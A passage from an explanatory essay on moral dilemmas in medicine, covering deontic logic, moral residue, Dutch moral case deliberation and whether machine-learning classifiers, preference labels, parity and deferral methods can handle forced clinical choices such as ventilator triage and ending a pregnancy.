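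Lines 8 and 10 contradict each other. The principle in line 9 is hard to reject, because anyone who rejects it must also reject one of the two principles it follows from, that whatever is required is permitted and that "permitted" means "not forbidden". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this is the better argument for opponents. Even so, most of the debate has been about agglomeration, perhaps because of one influential essay.

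### Which premise to give up

That essay is *Ethical consistency*, which the British philosopher Bernard Williams first published in 1965. Williams kept "ought implies can" and gave up agglomeration. He pointed out that people in such a conflict think they ought to do each of two things but don't think they ought to do both, just as they can do each but not both.

Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, objects that ordinary reasoning depends on agglomeration. Suppose the law requires Smith to fight in the army or do alternative service, and Smith, a pacifist, ought not to fight. We would conclude that he ought to do the alternative service, but this follows only if we may combine his two duties. Beirlaen therefore keeps agglomeration only for cases where the person can do both things: if OA, OB and C(A & B), then O(A & B). A doctor with time to phone two families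 ought to phone both, but a doctor with one ventilator has no duty to put two patients on it. Opponents may complain that the exception was designed just to accommodate dilemmas, but it fits how people reason.

E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg gave up "ought implies can" instead. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong later supported this approach with the case of Adams, who promises to meet Brown at six and then goes to a film too far away to get back in time. Adams surely can't cancel his duty by making it impossible to perform. But he caused the problem, and even Aquinas accepted that people who do wrong can leave themselves with only wrong options. The doctor with two patients has done nothing wrong beforehand, so the example gives limited support to the claim that she has a duty she can't perform.

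Neither approach answers the consistency argument, which uses neither principle. Defenders of dilemmas usually respond by denying inheritance, a principle with a well-known problem. A doctor ought to treat her patient's sepsis, and she can treat it only if the patient has it. By inheritance, the patient ought to have sepsis. Opponents can avoid this absurd result by limiting inheritance to what the doctor herself does or fails to do. The limited principle still covers failing to save the first patient, so it is enough for their argument.

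Defenders then have to claim, more boldly, that a duty to save the second patient does not include a duty to abandon the first, even though the doctor cannot save the second without abandoning the first. People who accept the doctrine of double effect may find this natural, since they already distinguish what a doctor intends from what she only foresees.

Hardly anyone gives up the consistency principle entirely. Lemmon admitted that without it the logic of duty would contain only truisms and paradoxes. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (Sayre-McCord, 2013) describes a more limited denial, on which an act can be required and permitted under one duty but forbidden under another. Sayre-McCord argues against dilemmas but concedes that replies like these avoid contradiction. The logic shows what people must give up to believe in dilemmas, and the two sides disagree about whether that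 is too much.

Marcus argued that a moral code can produce dilemmas without being inconsistent. She called a set of rules consistent if people could obey all of them in some possible world. "Treat every patient who needs a ventilator" passes this test, because there could have been enough ventilators. A doctor with too few ventilators still can't obey the rule, but the fault may lie in the circumstances rather than the rule.

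### Save one or the other

Opponents usually explain an apparent dilemma by saying that one duty overrides the other, even if nobody can tell which. McConnell compares this to history and physics, where conflicting evidence doesn't mean a question has no answer. The explanation fails when the same duty applies with equal force on both sides.

William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice* contains the most famous example. A guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live and which will die. If she refuses, both will die. Her duty to protect her children applies to both of them, so it makes no sense to say that the duty overrides itself.

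Opponents reply that Sophie has only one duty, to save one child or the other. In symbols, they replace OA and OB with O(A ∨ B), where ∨ means "or". Most people think this way about a swimmer who can reach only one of two drowning strangers. The swimmer does nothing wrong by saving either. The reply also applies to options that are on a par, meaning that they can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equal. Lord Justice Ward reasoned similarly about the conjoined twins when he held that doctors who could not fulfil their duty to both had to be free to choose.

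Sayre-McCord gives a moral reason for preferring the single duty. Saying that Sophie does wrong whatever she chooses treats a victim as a wrongdoer. We would think a legal system unjust if it made every available act a crime and then punished people for acting. Most defenders of dilemmas agree that it is unfair to demand the impossible. Sayre-McCord argues that each of their theories has a "fairer counterpart", which is the same except that it replaces each impossible pair of duties with a duty to do one or the other, and that this counterpart is better by the original theory's own standards.

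One objection is that a fairer morality may not be the true one. Discovering that a country's laws are unfair gives us a reason to change them, but no reason to think we misread them. Sayre-McCord replies that morality is different, because working out which principles deserve our allegiance is part of working out what morality requires. This is plausible, but someone who thinks life can unfairly leave a person with only wrong options can reasonably reject it.

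A duty to do "one or the other" is more convincing when both acts are required than when both are forbidden. The swimmer fulfils a duty to the person she saves and does nothing to the person she can't reach. But a surgeon who must not kill either of two patients doesn't satisfy the ban on killing one by sparing the other. A duty to "kill one or the other" sounds like permission to break that ban. The Stanford Encyclopedia puts Sophie's case in the second category because whatever she does seems forbidden.

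Peter Vallentyne argued that plausible principles of duty may rule out cases where incompatible acts are both required without ruling out cases where every act is forbidden. Sophie has three options: naming her son, naming her daughter and refusing to choose. If all three are forbidden, avoiding one still leaves two others, so the consistency argument does not make any single act both required and forbidden. Those who deny that every option can be wrong also need agglomeration to derive a contradiction.

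Choosing which of two patients gets an unused ventilator resembles the swimmer's choice. Taking a ventilator from Joan to give it to Helen is closer to Sophie's choice if you think doctors must not take it away and must not let Helen die. Catholic writers who forbid fetal craniotomy avoid a dilemma because they think the duty to save the woman gives way to an absolute ban on direct killing.

### Moral residue

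*Moral residue* is the regret, guilt or duty to make amends that remains even after the best available choice. Williams made it central to the debate by comparing conflicts between duties with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. If I discover that one of two conflicting beliefs is false, I drop it, but if I satisfy one of two conflicting desires, I may still want the other thing. Williams thought duties were more like desires in that the one not acted on can persist.

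Marcus also thought that guilt could be appropriate whichever duty a person fulfilled. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who was torn between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother, who depended on him. The argument from residue goes like this:

1. If he leaves, he will feel guilty about his mother, and the guilt will be appropriate.
2. If he stays, he will feel guilty about not fighting, and that guilt will be equally appropriate.
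3. Guilt is appropriate only if someone has done wrong.
4. So he does wrong whatever he does.

McConnell objects to the first two steps. Some painful feeling is appropriate, but it may be regret, which requires only that something bad has happened or something good has been lost. The army medic who amputates a leg with too little anaesthetic can regret the pain without having done wrong. Insisting that the student should feel guilt assumes that he did wrong, which the argument was meant to prove. Fives (2024) raises a related objection, that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason.

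Other critics reject the third step. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Bill, a careful driver who kills a seven-year-old boy when the boy's sledge slides under the car. Bill is not at fault, but most people would be disturbed if he said that he had nothing to feel guilty about and owed the parents no apology. Amends can also be appropriate without wrongdoing, as when someone breaks a trivial promise to a friend in order to help a person in need and then makes it up to the friend.

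These objections seem right, and they weaken the argument considerably. We would expect people to have strong feelings after a tragic choice whether or not dilemmas exist. People may automatically feel guilty after doing something that is normally wrong, even when they had an excellent reason.

In medicine, the term "moral residue" has more than one meaning. Beauchamp and Childress use it broadly, for something that remains after even the best action. Bennett and Eagan Chamberlin (2012), in *Resisting Moral Residue*, contrast this with the narrower usage of George Webster and Françoise Baylis, who reserve it for people whom a serious compromise of their values has permanently changed. Their example is a medical student who felt dirty after a senior doctor told her to perform a pelvic examination on an unconscious patient. The student thought she knew what was right and gave in to authority,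 so her distress, though real, is not evidence of a dilemma.

### Lisa Tessman on failure without blame

The American philosopher Lisa Tessman defends a different kind of unavoidable wrong. In *Moral Failure* (2016), a reply to critics of her book of the same name, she distinguishes *negotiable* from *non-negotiable* moral requirements. A negotiable requirement concerns something people can replace or compensate for, and it no longer applies when a more important one overrides it. For example, a doctor who misses lunch with a friend to treat an emergency can have lunch another day. A non-negotiable requirement still applies even if nobody can fulfil it.

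For Tessman, a requirement is non-negotiable if it protects something irreplaceable and if breaking it imposes "a cost that no one should have to bear". According to a review of her book *Moral Failure* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she sets the limit using the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities central to human dignity. Pushing someone below an acceptable level of these is a serious wrong, even as part of the best available choice.

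Tessman also uses "dilemma" more broadly than most philosophers. She counts a conflict between two moral requirements as a dilemma if the overridden one remains in force, even when the other should clearly guide the decision. Many of her dilemmas are therefore tragic choices in which one option is less bad. If two patients need the same ventilator and one has much better odds, Tessman can agree that the doctor should treat that patient and still hold that the doctor fails the other.

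She does not conclude that the doctor deserves blame. This answers much of Sayre-McCord's complaint, which concerns wrongs that justify condemnation or guilt. A doctor may be right that she failed a patient, even though it would be unfair for anyone, including herself, to blame her. Sayre-McCord could accept that an important claim went unmet and would object only to calling this wrongdoing.

Tessman supports her view with research suggesting that people make most moral judgements quickly and intuitively. On her account, someone can feel both "I must" and "I can't" because people apply the principle that "ought" implies "can" only when they reason more slowly. The reviewer accepts that people have these experiences but doubts that they reveal what morality requires. Those who deny that moral dilemmas exist use the same kind of psychology to explain guilt away, so it can hardly settle the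 question.

The reviewer also finds the view both extremely demanding and not demanding at all, because nobody can perform an impossible duty and so the view seems to require only that people feel awful. That is a fair worry about a single doctor at a bedside, but a hospital or a government has more options. Tessman thinks leaders owe every citizen the basic capabilities even when resources make this impossible. She notices that once the money for an expensive treatment has run out, people may stop believing that anyone was owed it. Describing the refusal to provide that treatment as a failure makes the shortage harder to forget.

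### Moral case deliberation in Dutch hospitals

Many Dutch hospitals use *moral case deliberation* to discuss choices of this kind. A trained facilitator helps the clinicians involved in a real case examine it together, but does not advise them on what to do. In a common version called the dilemma method, the group describes two options that exclude each other and states the harm that each would cause. Participants compare the values of everyone affected and look for alternatives. Each person then makes a choice and suggests how to repair the harm it would do.

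One group used this method for a 38-year-old pregnant woman who already had several children. She was admitted to hospital at ten weeks with weakness on one side of her body and later had seizures. At 16 weeks surgeons found a brain tumour that was too extensive to treat. Ending the pregnancy would not have improved her prognosis, and she wanted to continue it.

The clinicians met when she was 20 weeks pregnant. They could give her antibiotics and feed her through a tube, which might keep her alive long enough for the baby but would prolong her suffering. Or they could provide only comfort care, which would leave the baby with little chance of survival. A scan had also suggested that the baby's gullet had not formed properly. Most of the group favoured comfort care. The woman was still mentally competent but too ill to attend. The group planned a home visit to explain the decision, but it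 did not take place because her GP had taken over contact with the family.

By the second meeting, at 27 weeks, the baby could have survived birth and the woman could no longer speak. The clinicians decided to delay the birth as long as possible, but still without invasive treatment to prolong her life. A scan they arranged at her home showed that the baby had died, and the woman died that evening.

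A year later, researchers interviewed ten of the twelve professionals who had attended the meetings. The interviewees said the discussions had made the two options and their harms clear and helped them understand how colleagues saw the case. Many valued the structure because it stopped emotion from taking over. Two did not feel supported by the method, and one of them called the lists of pros and cons "a little contrived". Another wanted more room for emotion.

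The interviews record ten people's memories of a single case, and the researchers did not compare them with a team that had no such meetings. The interviews can suggest what the method does for participants, but not whether it leads to better decisions. The researchers also chose the case because it fitted their definition of a tragic situation, in which every option is morally objectionable, so the fact that the clinicians found it tragic is not evidence that moral dilemmas exist.

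In *Addressing harm in moral case deliberation*, Spronk, Widdershoven and Alma (2020) interviewed twelve facilitators, eight of whom used the dilemma method. Facilitators said that naming the harm on both sides helped people stop looking for a harmless solution, and that some found this a relief. Naming the harm also encouraged people to ask what they could still repair. After one team decided to turn off a young woman's ventilator, the repair was mostly talking to her distressed family and explaining the decision.

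Some facilitators had doubts. One avoided asking directly about harm for fear of dwelling on horrors, another thought groups should sometimes also discuss each option's benefits, and a third wanted a separate list of irreparable harms. Facilitators have an interest in thinking that their meetings help, and one of the researchers had co-written a published account of the dilemma method. Patients or sceptical staff might have described the meetings differently.

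The method could also make some people feel worse. Tuvida, in *Beyond Moral Regret Asymmetric Altruism and the Problem of Tragic Dilemmas*, cites research in which more deliberation increased regret, though he rejects handing tragic choices to others to escape guilt. A randomised trial can test the effect on staff better than interviews can. Kok, Zegers and colleagues, in *Effect of Structural Moral Case Deliberation on Burnout Symptoms, Moral Distress*, ran one in intensive care that measured burnout, moral distress and team climate. None of these outcomes measures whether the staff chose well, because a team may feel better about a bad decision or worse about a good one.

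### Can the less-worse option be right?

According to McConnell, if one option is less bad than the others, the doctor ought to choose it, all things considered. She may regret having had to choose, but she has no reason to regret her choice. If neither of two options is less bad, either is right, according to the "one or the other" reply.

If strict dilemmas exist, then in some forced choices neither option is less wrong, because neither duty overrides the other. A doctor in that position does wrong whichever she chooses. Better evidence or more careful reasoning could not identify the right choice, because there isn't one. A hospital could still choose fairly, such as by lottery, but the option chosen would still be wrong.

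Tessman holds that the least bad option can still be a moral failure. She separates deciding what to do from judging what was done, and objects to the idea that we "have not failed" if we choose the best of several awful options. She wants us to recognize how awful the act was instead of feeling righteous about it.

The disagreement often makes no difference to the decision. Suppose the woman at 21 weeks develops a clear infection and asks her doctors to end the pregnancy. McConnell and Tessman could both accept that the doctors should do so. McConnell would call it right, while Tessman could still call it a failure, but only if the fetus had a claim that no one should have to lose. The argument about dilemmas cannot establish that it had such a claim.

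They could also agree on much of what should happen afterwards. The doctors may owe the woman an explanation and support whether or not they did wrong. When a patient is dying because there is no bed, staff can still make sure that the patient does not die alone, as Tuvida recommends. And anyone can ask, as Nussbaum does following the German philosopher Hegel, whether people could change their practices so that the same choice does not arise again. Safer caesareans removed the choice between mother and baby for many women in obstructed labour.

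## Can a forced choice be treated as a classification problem?

People who disagree about whether every option is wrong can still agree on what to do, and a hospital might want software only to recommend an action. For the woman at 21 weeks, developers could already build a classifier that chooses between "end the pregnancy" and "wait". Critics object that a prediction leaves out part of the decision, that the training labels are not right answers, that sometimes neither option is better, and that any consistent ranking may violate principles people won't give up.

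### A forecast does not fix an action

Suppose the doctors knew the odds exactly. If the woman waits, she dies with probability *p* and the baby survives with probability *q*. If she ends the pregnancy, she dies with probability *a* and the fetus certainly dies. Let *M* stand for how bad her death would be and *B* for how bad the death of the fetus or baby would be. To get the expected loss of each option, multiply each weight by the probability of that death and add the results:

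- Waiting: *pM* + (1 − *q*)*B*
- Ending the pregnancy: *aM* + *B*

Ending the pregnancy has the lower expected loss when *qB* < (*p* − *a*)*M*. If waiting is the more dangerous option for her, this is the same as

*M*/*B* > *q*/(*p* − *a*).

The right-hand side is the number of babies that waiting would save for each extra woman who died. Busey's figures for caesareans and craniotomies fit the same formula. In Dresden, caesareans saved about 15 babies for each extra woman who died, but in his wider figures they saved only about five. A doctor who thought a woman's death ten times as bad as a baby's would have chosen the caesarean in Dresden and craniotomy elsewhere.

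For the woman at 21 weeks, invented probabilities of *p* = 0.10, *a* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.30 give a ratio of 0.30/0.09, or about 3.3. Ending the pregnancy then has the lower expected loss only if her death is considered more than 3.3 times as bad as the baby's. If the baby's chance of survival is only 5%, the ratio falls to 0.56, and ending the pregnancy has the lower expected loss even for someone who thinks the baby's death is one and a half times as bad as hers.

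Records of past patients can help doctors estimate *p*, *a* and *q*, but not *M*/*B*. A fixed threshold still implies a value of *M*/*B* without stating it. Suppose a hospital's software recommends ending the pregnancy whenever waiting carries a 10% risk of death for the woman. If the fetus has a 30% chance of survival, that threshold implies that her life is worth 3.3 times the baby's. If the fetus has a 5% chance, it implies that her life is worth 0.56 times the baby's. The hospital would be applying values that differ sixfold between the two women, although nobody chose that difference.

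A classifier may also report its forecast in a form that doctors can't use. *Decisions* (2025), a textbook chapter on the limits of machine learning, describes a disease with three possible treatments. With the mild one, the patient loses four years of life if the disease is present and none if it is absent. With the intensive one, the reverse is true, and with the intermediate one, the patient loses a year either way. The mild treatment is best if the probability of disease is below 25%, the intensive one if it is above 75%, and the intermediate one in between. If a classifier reports only "disease present", the doctor can't tell whether the probability is 60% or 90%, and so can't choose a treatment.

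Many systems output a score between 0 and 1, but the score may not be a probability. For one real classifier in the chapter, scores between 0.5 and 0.75 corresponded to true frequencies of about 75% to 90%. A doctor who treated those scores as probabilities would choose the intermediate treatment when the intensive one was better, and some patients would lose about seven months of life on average.

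Developers can fix much of this by checking that the system's probabilities match real frequencies and by leaving the weights to people. The woman is the obvious person to ask, and the question that follows from the formula is fairly clear: how much extra risk would she accept for this chance of a living baby? People who disagree about the ratio of the weights can sometimes still make the same choice. When the baby's chance is 5%, someone who weighs the two deaths equally and someone who thinks the woman's is ten times as bad both favour ending the pregnancy. They disagree only when the baby's chance is better.

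Other problems with the formula are harder to fix. If the woman refuses to end the pregnancy, the doctors may not end it at any value of *M*/*B*, so her decision has to limit the options rather than enter the formula as another weight. The formula also treats a death that doctors cause the same as a death they fail to prevent. McCarthy, who forbids direct killing whatever the benefit, would reject the calculation at any ratio. Finally, the formula counts only deaths, although a woman with sepsis can lose her womb and a very premature baby may survive with serious disabilities. Developers could add those outcomes, but they would have to give each one a weight.

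The odds are also much less certain than the example suggests. Dividing the British survival figure of 28% by the death rate of 549 per 100,000 gives a ratio of about 51, assuming that ending the pregnancy carries no risk. Over the plausible range for that death rate, the ratio runs from 14 to 185. A woman with signs of infection is in much more danger than the average woman in that study, but nobody has measured how much more.

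### What the labels record

If a hospital trained the system on past decisions to avoid choosing weights itself, it would be relying on however the doctors had balanced the two lives, and each label would record only what a doctor did. If two classifiers had been trained separately on the records of the two obstetricians whose craniotomy rates differed twentyfold, one would have recommended the operation about 20 times as often as the other. Each would still have scored well when tested on records from the doctor whose decisions it was trained on.

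Training on outcomes has a different problem, because each patient's record shows the outcome of only one option. If a woman ends her pregnancy, nobody learns whether the baby would have lived. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail, where if a judge detains someone, nobody learns what that person would have done if released. Inferring the missing outcome from the records requires extra assumptions that nobody can fully check.

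In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) measured how much these assumptions can matter, using data on 2,676 patients treated at one American hospital after their hearts stopped. Doctors often withdraw life support from such patients if they expect them never to wake, and the patients then die. In the study, 1,650 patients (61.7%) died this way, so nobody could know whether they would otherwise have recovered. The researchers filled in the missing labels in ten ways, some based on past decisions and others on estimates from a panel of 38 specialists.

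The ten resulting models performed about equally well on patients whose outcomes were known. But for 19.6% of the test patients with unknown outcomes, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while another predicted a chance above 10%. The usual tests could not show which model to trust, and a forecast of no chance might persuade a family to agree to turn off a ventilator.

The simplest and most dangerous assumption is that everyone who died after treatment was withdrawn would have died anyway. A model trained on this assumption largely learns to predict when doctors withdraw treatment. If doctors then follow its pessimistic forecasts, more patients die, and their deaths seem to confirm the forecasts.

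*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 cardiac arrest patients, 1,429 of whom had hidden outcomes. For each of those 1,429, three to five experts estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive if treatment had continued. When the researchers trained their model to agree more closely with the experts, it generally became less accurate on patients whose outcomes were known. The experts' estimates are probably better than assuming that none of the patients with hidden outcomes would have recovered, but nobody can check them.

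A known outcome can also mislead. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out, in discussing how to grade decisions, that the result depends partly on luck. If a woman waits despite terrible odds and goes home with a healthy baby, that doesn't show that waiting was wise.

Developers could instead ask people what ought to happen. The wording of the question then matters more than one might expect, as Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found. They made up four simple rules: a dress code, a school meals policy, a code for dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each rule banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each rule they collected 2,000 pictures or short texts, and 20 online workers labelled every item in each of two ways:

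- **Facts only:** workers said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted the item as a violation if a worker ticked any of them.
- **Judgement:** workers read the rule and said whether the item broke it.

The share of workers whose answers amounted to "violation" differed between the two methods by about 10 percentage points on average for clothing and comments, and by about 20 for meals and dogs, although the methods should logically give the same result. The facts-only labels were usually harsher. For meals, 37.8% of items received significantly different labels, rising to 63% among items on which workers disagreed a lot. Telling the facts-only workers about the context, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school, did not close the gap.

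The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested how well the models predicted people's judgements. Models trained on the facts-only labels found too many violations. They lost as much accuracy as if the researchers had corrupted 20 to 40% of the labels or thrown away 50 to 95% of the data. One possible explanation is that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could hurt somebody.

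A hospital could make the same mistake by labelling old records "infected" or "not infected" and then applying the rule "if infected, end the pregnancy". Asking obstetricians directly whether each pregnancy should end might produce different labels. The experiment can't show how much the labels would differ, or in which direction, because its participants were online workers judging lunches and dogs.

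The best reply is to ask the right people the right question. Thoral and colleagues did something similar with their intensive-care doctors. Individual mistakes tend to cancel out with enough judges, but shared mistakes remain, and obstetricians trained in the same country may share many.

Flanigan and Si (2026) argue in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that even excellent labels for single cases can miss values that concern the whole pattern of decisions, such as the view that harm should not fall disproportionately on one group. A doctor choosing between two patients for one ventilator cannot express the view that SOFA scores should not push Black patients down the list in general. Flanigan and Si prove that a system learning from such choices can lose some of these values completely, because no set of answers would reveal them.

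### Options on a par

Asking people to choose between two options also forces an answer from those who are torn. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes developers who collect human preferences to train AI for generally not letting people answer that the options are incomparable. If some pairs have no ranking, many of the resulting labels record preferences that nobody had.

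The Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, argues that people often face options that are on a par, which can still be compared. Typically, each is better in some respects. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, sets out her main argument, known as the *small-improvement argument*, using two desserts:

1. Someone who has tasted both finds apple pie neither better nor worse than lemon sorbet.
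2. Apple pie with whipped cream tastes better to her than apple pie without it.
3. Apple pie with whipped cream still doesn't taste better to her than the sorbet.
4. If the plain pie and the sorbet were equally good, the pie with cream would have to taste better than the sorbet. So they are not equally good.
5. The plain pie is therefore neither better than the sorbet, nor worse, nor equal to it.

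A pregnant woman could be in the same position. Suppose that waiting gives the baby a 30% chance of survival, and after long thought she finds neither option better. Then a new scan raises the estimate to 31%, which makes waiting slightly better than it was. If the options had been exactly equal, this improvement would settle the matter, but it would be strange for one percentage point to do so.

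A single score can't represent parity, because one score can only be higher than, lower than or equal to another. If equal scores meant "on a par", waiting with a 30% chance and waiting with a 31% chance would both have the same score as ending the pregnancy, and therefore the same score as each other, although one is clearly better. Treating any two options within, say, five points of each other as on a par would fail too, because the two versions of waiting would probably be that close.

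Goodman argues that parity puts a hard limit on AI. Developers train a learned system to maximise or minimise an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about a result to one number. If parity exists, no single number can represent the choice. A system also can't work out what people value just by watching them, because someone who picks pie over sorbet may not think the pie is better.

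Chang believes people can still choose rationally when their reasons run out, by committing to an option and so giving themselves a new reason for it. A woman who has had two miscarriages might commit to giving this pregnancy every chance. Goodman thinks only moral agents can do this, and that delegating some of these choices to AI is "not only impossible, it is unconscionable". His own example is fairness in hiring, where statistical definitions of fairness conflict. He thinks some are on a par, so people have to commit to one before they build the system.

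Other philosophers accept that such choices are hard but deny that there is a fourth relation. John Broome argues that "better than" is vague in the way that "bald" is. There may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald, and losing one more hair doesn't change that. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether waiting is better than ending the pregnancy, and one more percentage point may not change that either. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) also treats uncertainty about values in AI design as a problem of vagueness, although it draws on Chang's work.

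A smaller group thinks the choice is hard only because the woman doesn't know whether one option is better or the two are exactly equal. Chang's dessert example is meant to rule this out, because people can hardly be wrong about what tastes better to them. But the example does much less to rule out ignorance about whether a woman's safety outweighs a baby's chance of life, because people can be wrong about morality.

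Chang says that someone facing uncertainty or vagueness may toss a coin, but that if the options are on a par, nothing about them permits a coin toss. A hospital that draws lots for a ventilator would then need an outside reason, which might be fairness to the patients. The distinction matters less for a classifier than for a person, because nobody can reliably supply a correct label whether the problem is ignorance, vagueness or parity.

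Goodman's limit applies to systems that use a single score, and developers don't have to use one. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) criticises both Goodman and Chang for saying too little about particular technologies. Wang suggests a system with several scoring formulas, each with slightly different weights, that would prefer an option only if every formula ranked it higher.

To apply this to the calculation for the woman at 21 weeks, suppose the hospital accepts any value of *M*/*B* from 1 to 5 as reasonable. If the baby has a 5% chance, all the formulas rank ending the pregnancy higher. If it has a 30% chance, formulas with a ratio below 3.3 rank waiting higher and those with a ratio above 3.3 rank ending the pregnancy higher, so the system reports a hard choice. At 31%, the dividing line moves to about 3.4. The formulas still rank the options differently, although waiting has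 improved under all of them. Chang describes this pattern, which a single score can't reproduce.

Wang has not built such a system, and someone would have to justify the limits of 1 and 5. Developers could try to learn these limits by letting people answer "I'm torn". In simulations by Flanigan and Si, allowing this answer considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn a person's values. But Wang doubts that most people can reliably distinguish options on a par from options that are equal or merely confusing. The same difficulty affects measurements of how often people or language models are undecided.

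Detecting a hard choice doesn't resolve it. Wang agrees with Chang that resolving one takes more than picking an option, and argues that no existing AI can revise its own goals as people do. That ability may not be desirable in an AI, because a system that could rewrite its priorities would be harder to understand and control.

### When every ranking breaks a principle

Reasonable triage rules can conflict even when each gives a clear ranking. Suppose a hospital committee uses three of the rules to choose among Helen, Ravi and Joan, the invented patients who need the same ventilator, and gives each rule one vote.

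| Rule | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most lives saved | Helen | Ravi | Joan |
| Youngest first | Ravi | Joan | Helen |
| First come, first served | Joan | Helen | Ravi |

Two of the three rules rank Helen above Ravi, two rank Ravi above Joan, and two rank Joan above Helen. These majorities form a cycle, so whoever gets the ventilator, two of the three rules rank someone else higher.

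The committee can escape this circle by replacing votes with points, as the Pittsburgh policy did, although it must then decide how many points each consideration is worth. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, drew attention to circles that no points system can escape. They come from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. One theorem by the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius goes roughly like this:

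1. Start with a population whose members all have excellent lives.
2. Make them slightly happier, and add a great many people whose lives are barely worth living. The result is no worse, because everyone in the first group gains and the newcomers have lives worth living.
3. Now imagine a population of the same total size in which everybody is equally well off, at a level only slightly above the newcomers'. If there are enough newcomers, this is at least as good, because it is so much more equal.
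4. Make everyone in that population slightly happier, though their lives are still barely worth living. This is clearly better.
5. By these steps, the fourth population is better than the first. But it also seems that some population with excellent lives must be at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living. If we started with that one, the fourth population can't be better.

Any formula that ranks all outcomes consistently breaks at least one of these principles. Learning the formula from human feedback doesn't help, because the people giving the feedback have the same conflicting intuitions. Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not use an objective function in the strict sense.

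The theorem doesn't establish that conclusion for most forced choices in medicine. Helen, Ravi and Joan already exist, whereas the theorem compares populations containing different people. Eckersley replies that a system for allocating doctors' time, tests and money trades off length of life, quality of life and fertility, and so affects who will exist. He also suspects that similar theorems hold for freedom, knowledge and other goals, but doesn't prove it. Researchers have proved a similar result for the definitions of fairness that Goodman discusses.

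Some philosophers accept one of the uncomfortable results, such as the conclusion that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any of these results into software while people disagree so deeply. That argument is persuasive for a system that acts by itself on a large scale, but less so for a committee that must give the ventilator to someone tonight and will break one of its rules whatever it does.

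Eckersley proposes building uncertainty into the objective in one of two ways. The first is a *partial ordering*, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others open. He proves that at least two comparisons in any such circle must stay open. For example, if the committee ranks Helen above Ravi and Ravi above Joan, consistency requires it to rank Helen above Joan, so it can't leave only that comparison open.

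The alternative is an *uncertain ordering*, which gives a probability, such as 70%, that one option is better than another. When comparisons form a circle, every complete ranking breaks at least one of them. If the circle has *n* comparisons, the chances of breaking each one must add up to at least 1, so at least one chance is 1/*n* or more, regardless of training. That limit is a third for the three patients and a quarter for the four populations.

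Explicit uncertainty stops a system from reporting a confident answer that it has no basis for, but someone still has to act. Eckersley suggests that a system could choose at random among the options likely enough to be best, or act only when one option is clearly ahead and otherwise ask for supervision. He also lists doing nothing, which in a forced choice is one of the harmful options, and he admits that none of his suggestions is ideal.

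### Ranking, displaying and deferring

Engineers who accept some of these objections can still build a useful system. The most modest one ranks one option above another only when it is at least as good for both patients and better for one of them. If the fetus has no chance of reaching viability, ending the pregnancy is safer for the woman and doesn't reduce the chance of a surviving baby, so the system can rank it above waiting. But if the fetus has even a one-in-a-million chance, the system can't rank the two, however ill the woman is. Wang makes the same criticism of this method in general, that it leaves easy choices unranked along with the hard ones. To rank more options, the system needs weights, or at least a range of them.

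Another approach is to show the objectives side by side and leave out any overall score. Eckersley told MIT Technology Review that a medical system could offer one option that maximises the patient's life span, another that minimises suffering and a third that minimises cost, and "hand the dilemma back to the humans". With the odds from the threshold calculation, a display for the woman at 21 weeks would look like this:

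| Option | Chance the woman survives | Chance the baby survives |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 90% | 30% |
| End the pregnancy | 99% | 0% |

The display lets the woman see what she would be giving up, without anyone having to fix *M*/*B* in advance. But someone still has to choose the columns, and she might change her mind if one showed the chance that she keeps her womb, or that the baby survives without serious disability. The display is also less helpful if she is unconscious and her relatives disagree.

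*Deferral* means handing a case back to a person instead of answering. In the simplest version, the system answers only when its probability for one class is above a cutoff, such as 90%. A more elaborate method, *learning to defer*, also uses the human expert's past performance. For each new case, the system estimates whether it or the expert is more likely to be right, and defers if it is the expert.

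*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested this on medical images that human readers had also interpreted. It added a third option, in which the system passes the case to a human with its own guidance. This version did better than the AI alone, humans alone, humans with AI guidance, and ordinary learning to defer.

Medical images suit this method because there is usually a right answer about what they show, even if finding it takes a biopsy. In a forced choice without a known right answer, an "error" is only a disagreement with the label. Suppose a system assigns a 95% probability that doctors would end a pregnancy like this one, because they nearly always do. It would answer without referring the case to anybody, even if this woman had a good reason to wait. The same system might defer a case that was morally simple but had puzzling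 blood results. This cutoff detects uncertainty about the facts or about doctors' behaviour, and may miss a conflict between values.

Chang is trying to build systems that defer to people because a choice is hard. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes her one-year project, which uses simplified "toy" models. When the system detects a hard choice, it asks people to clarify which values matter most, and their answer shapes both the outcome and how the algorithm works in future. In a February 2026 interview with Cherwell, *Ruth Chang* (2026), she said current AI still failed to recognise hard choices and forced a solution instead.

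Learning from people's answers makes sense for a hiring committee, which may want to treat later candidates consistently. It is riskier in obstetrics, because one woman's commitment to waiting is no reason for the next woman to wait.

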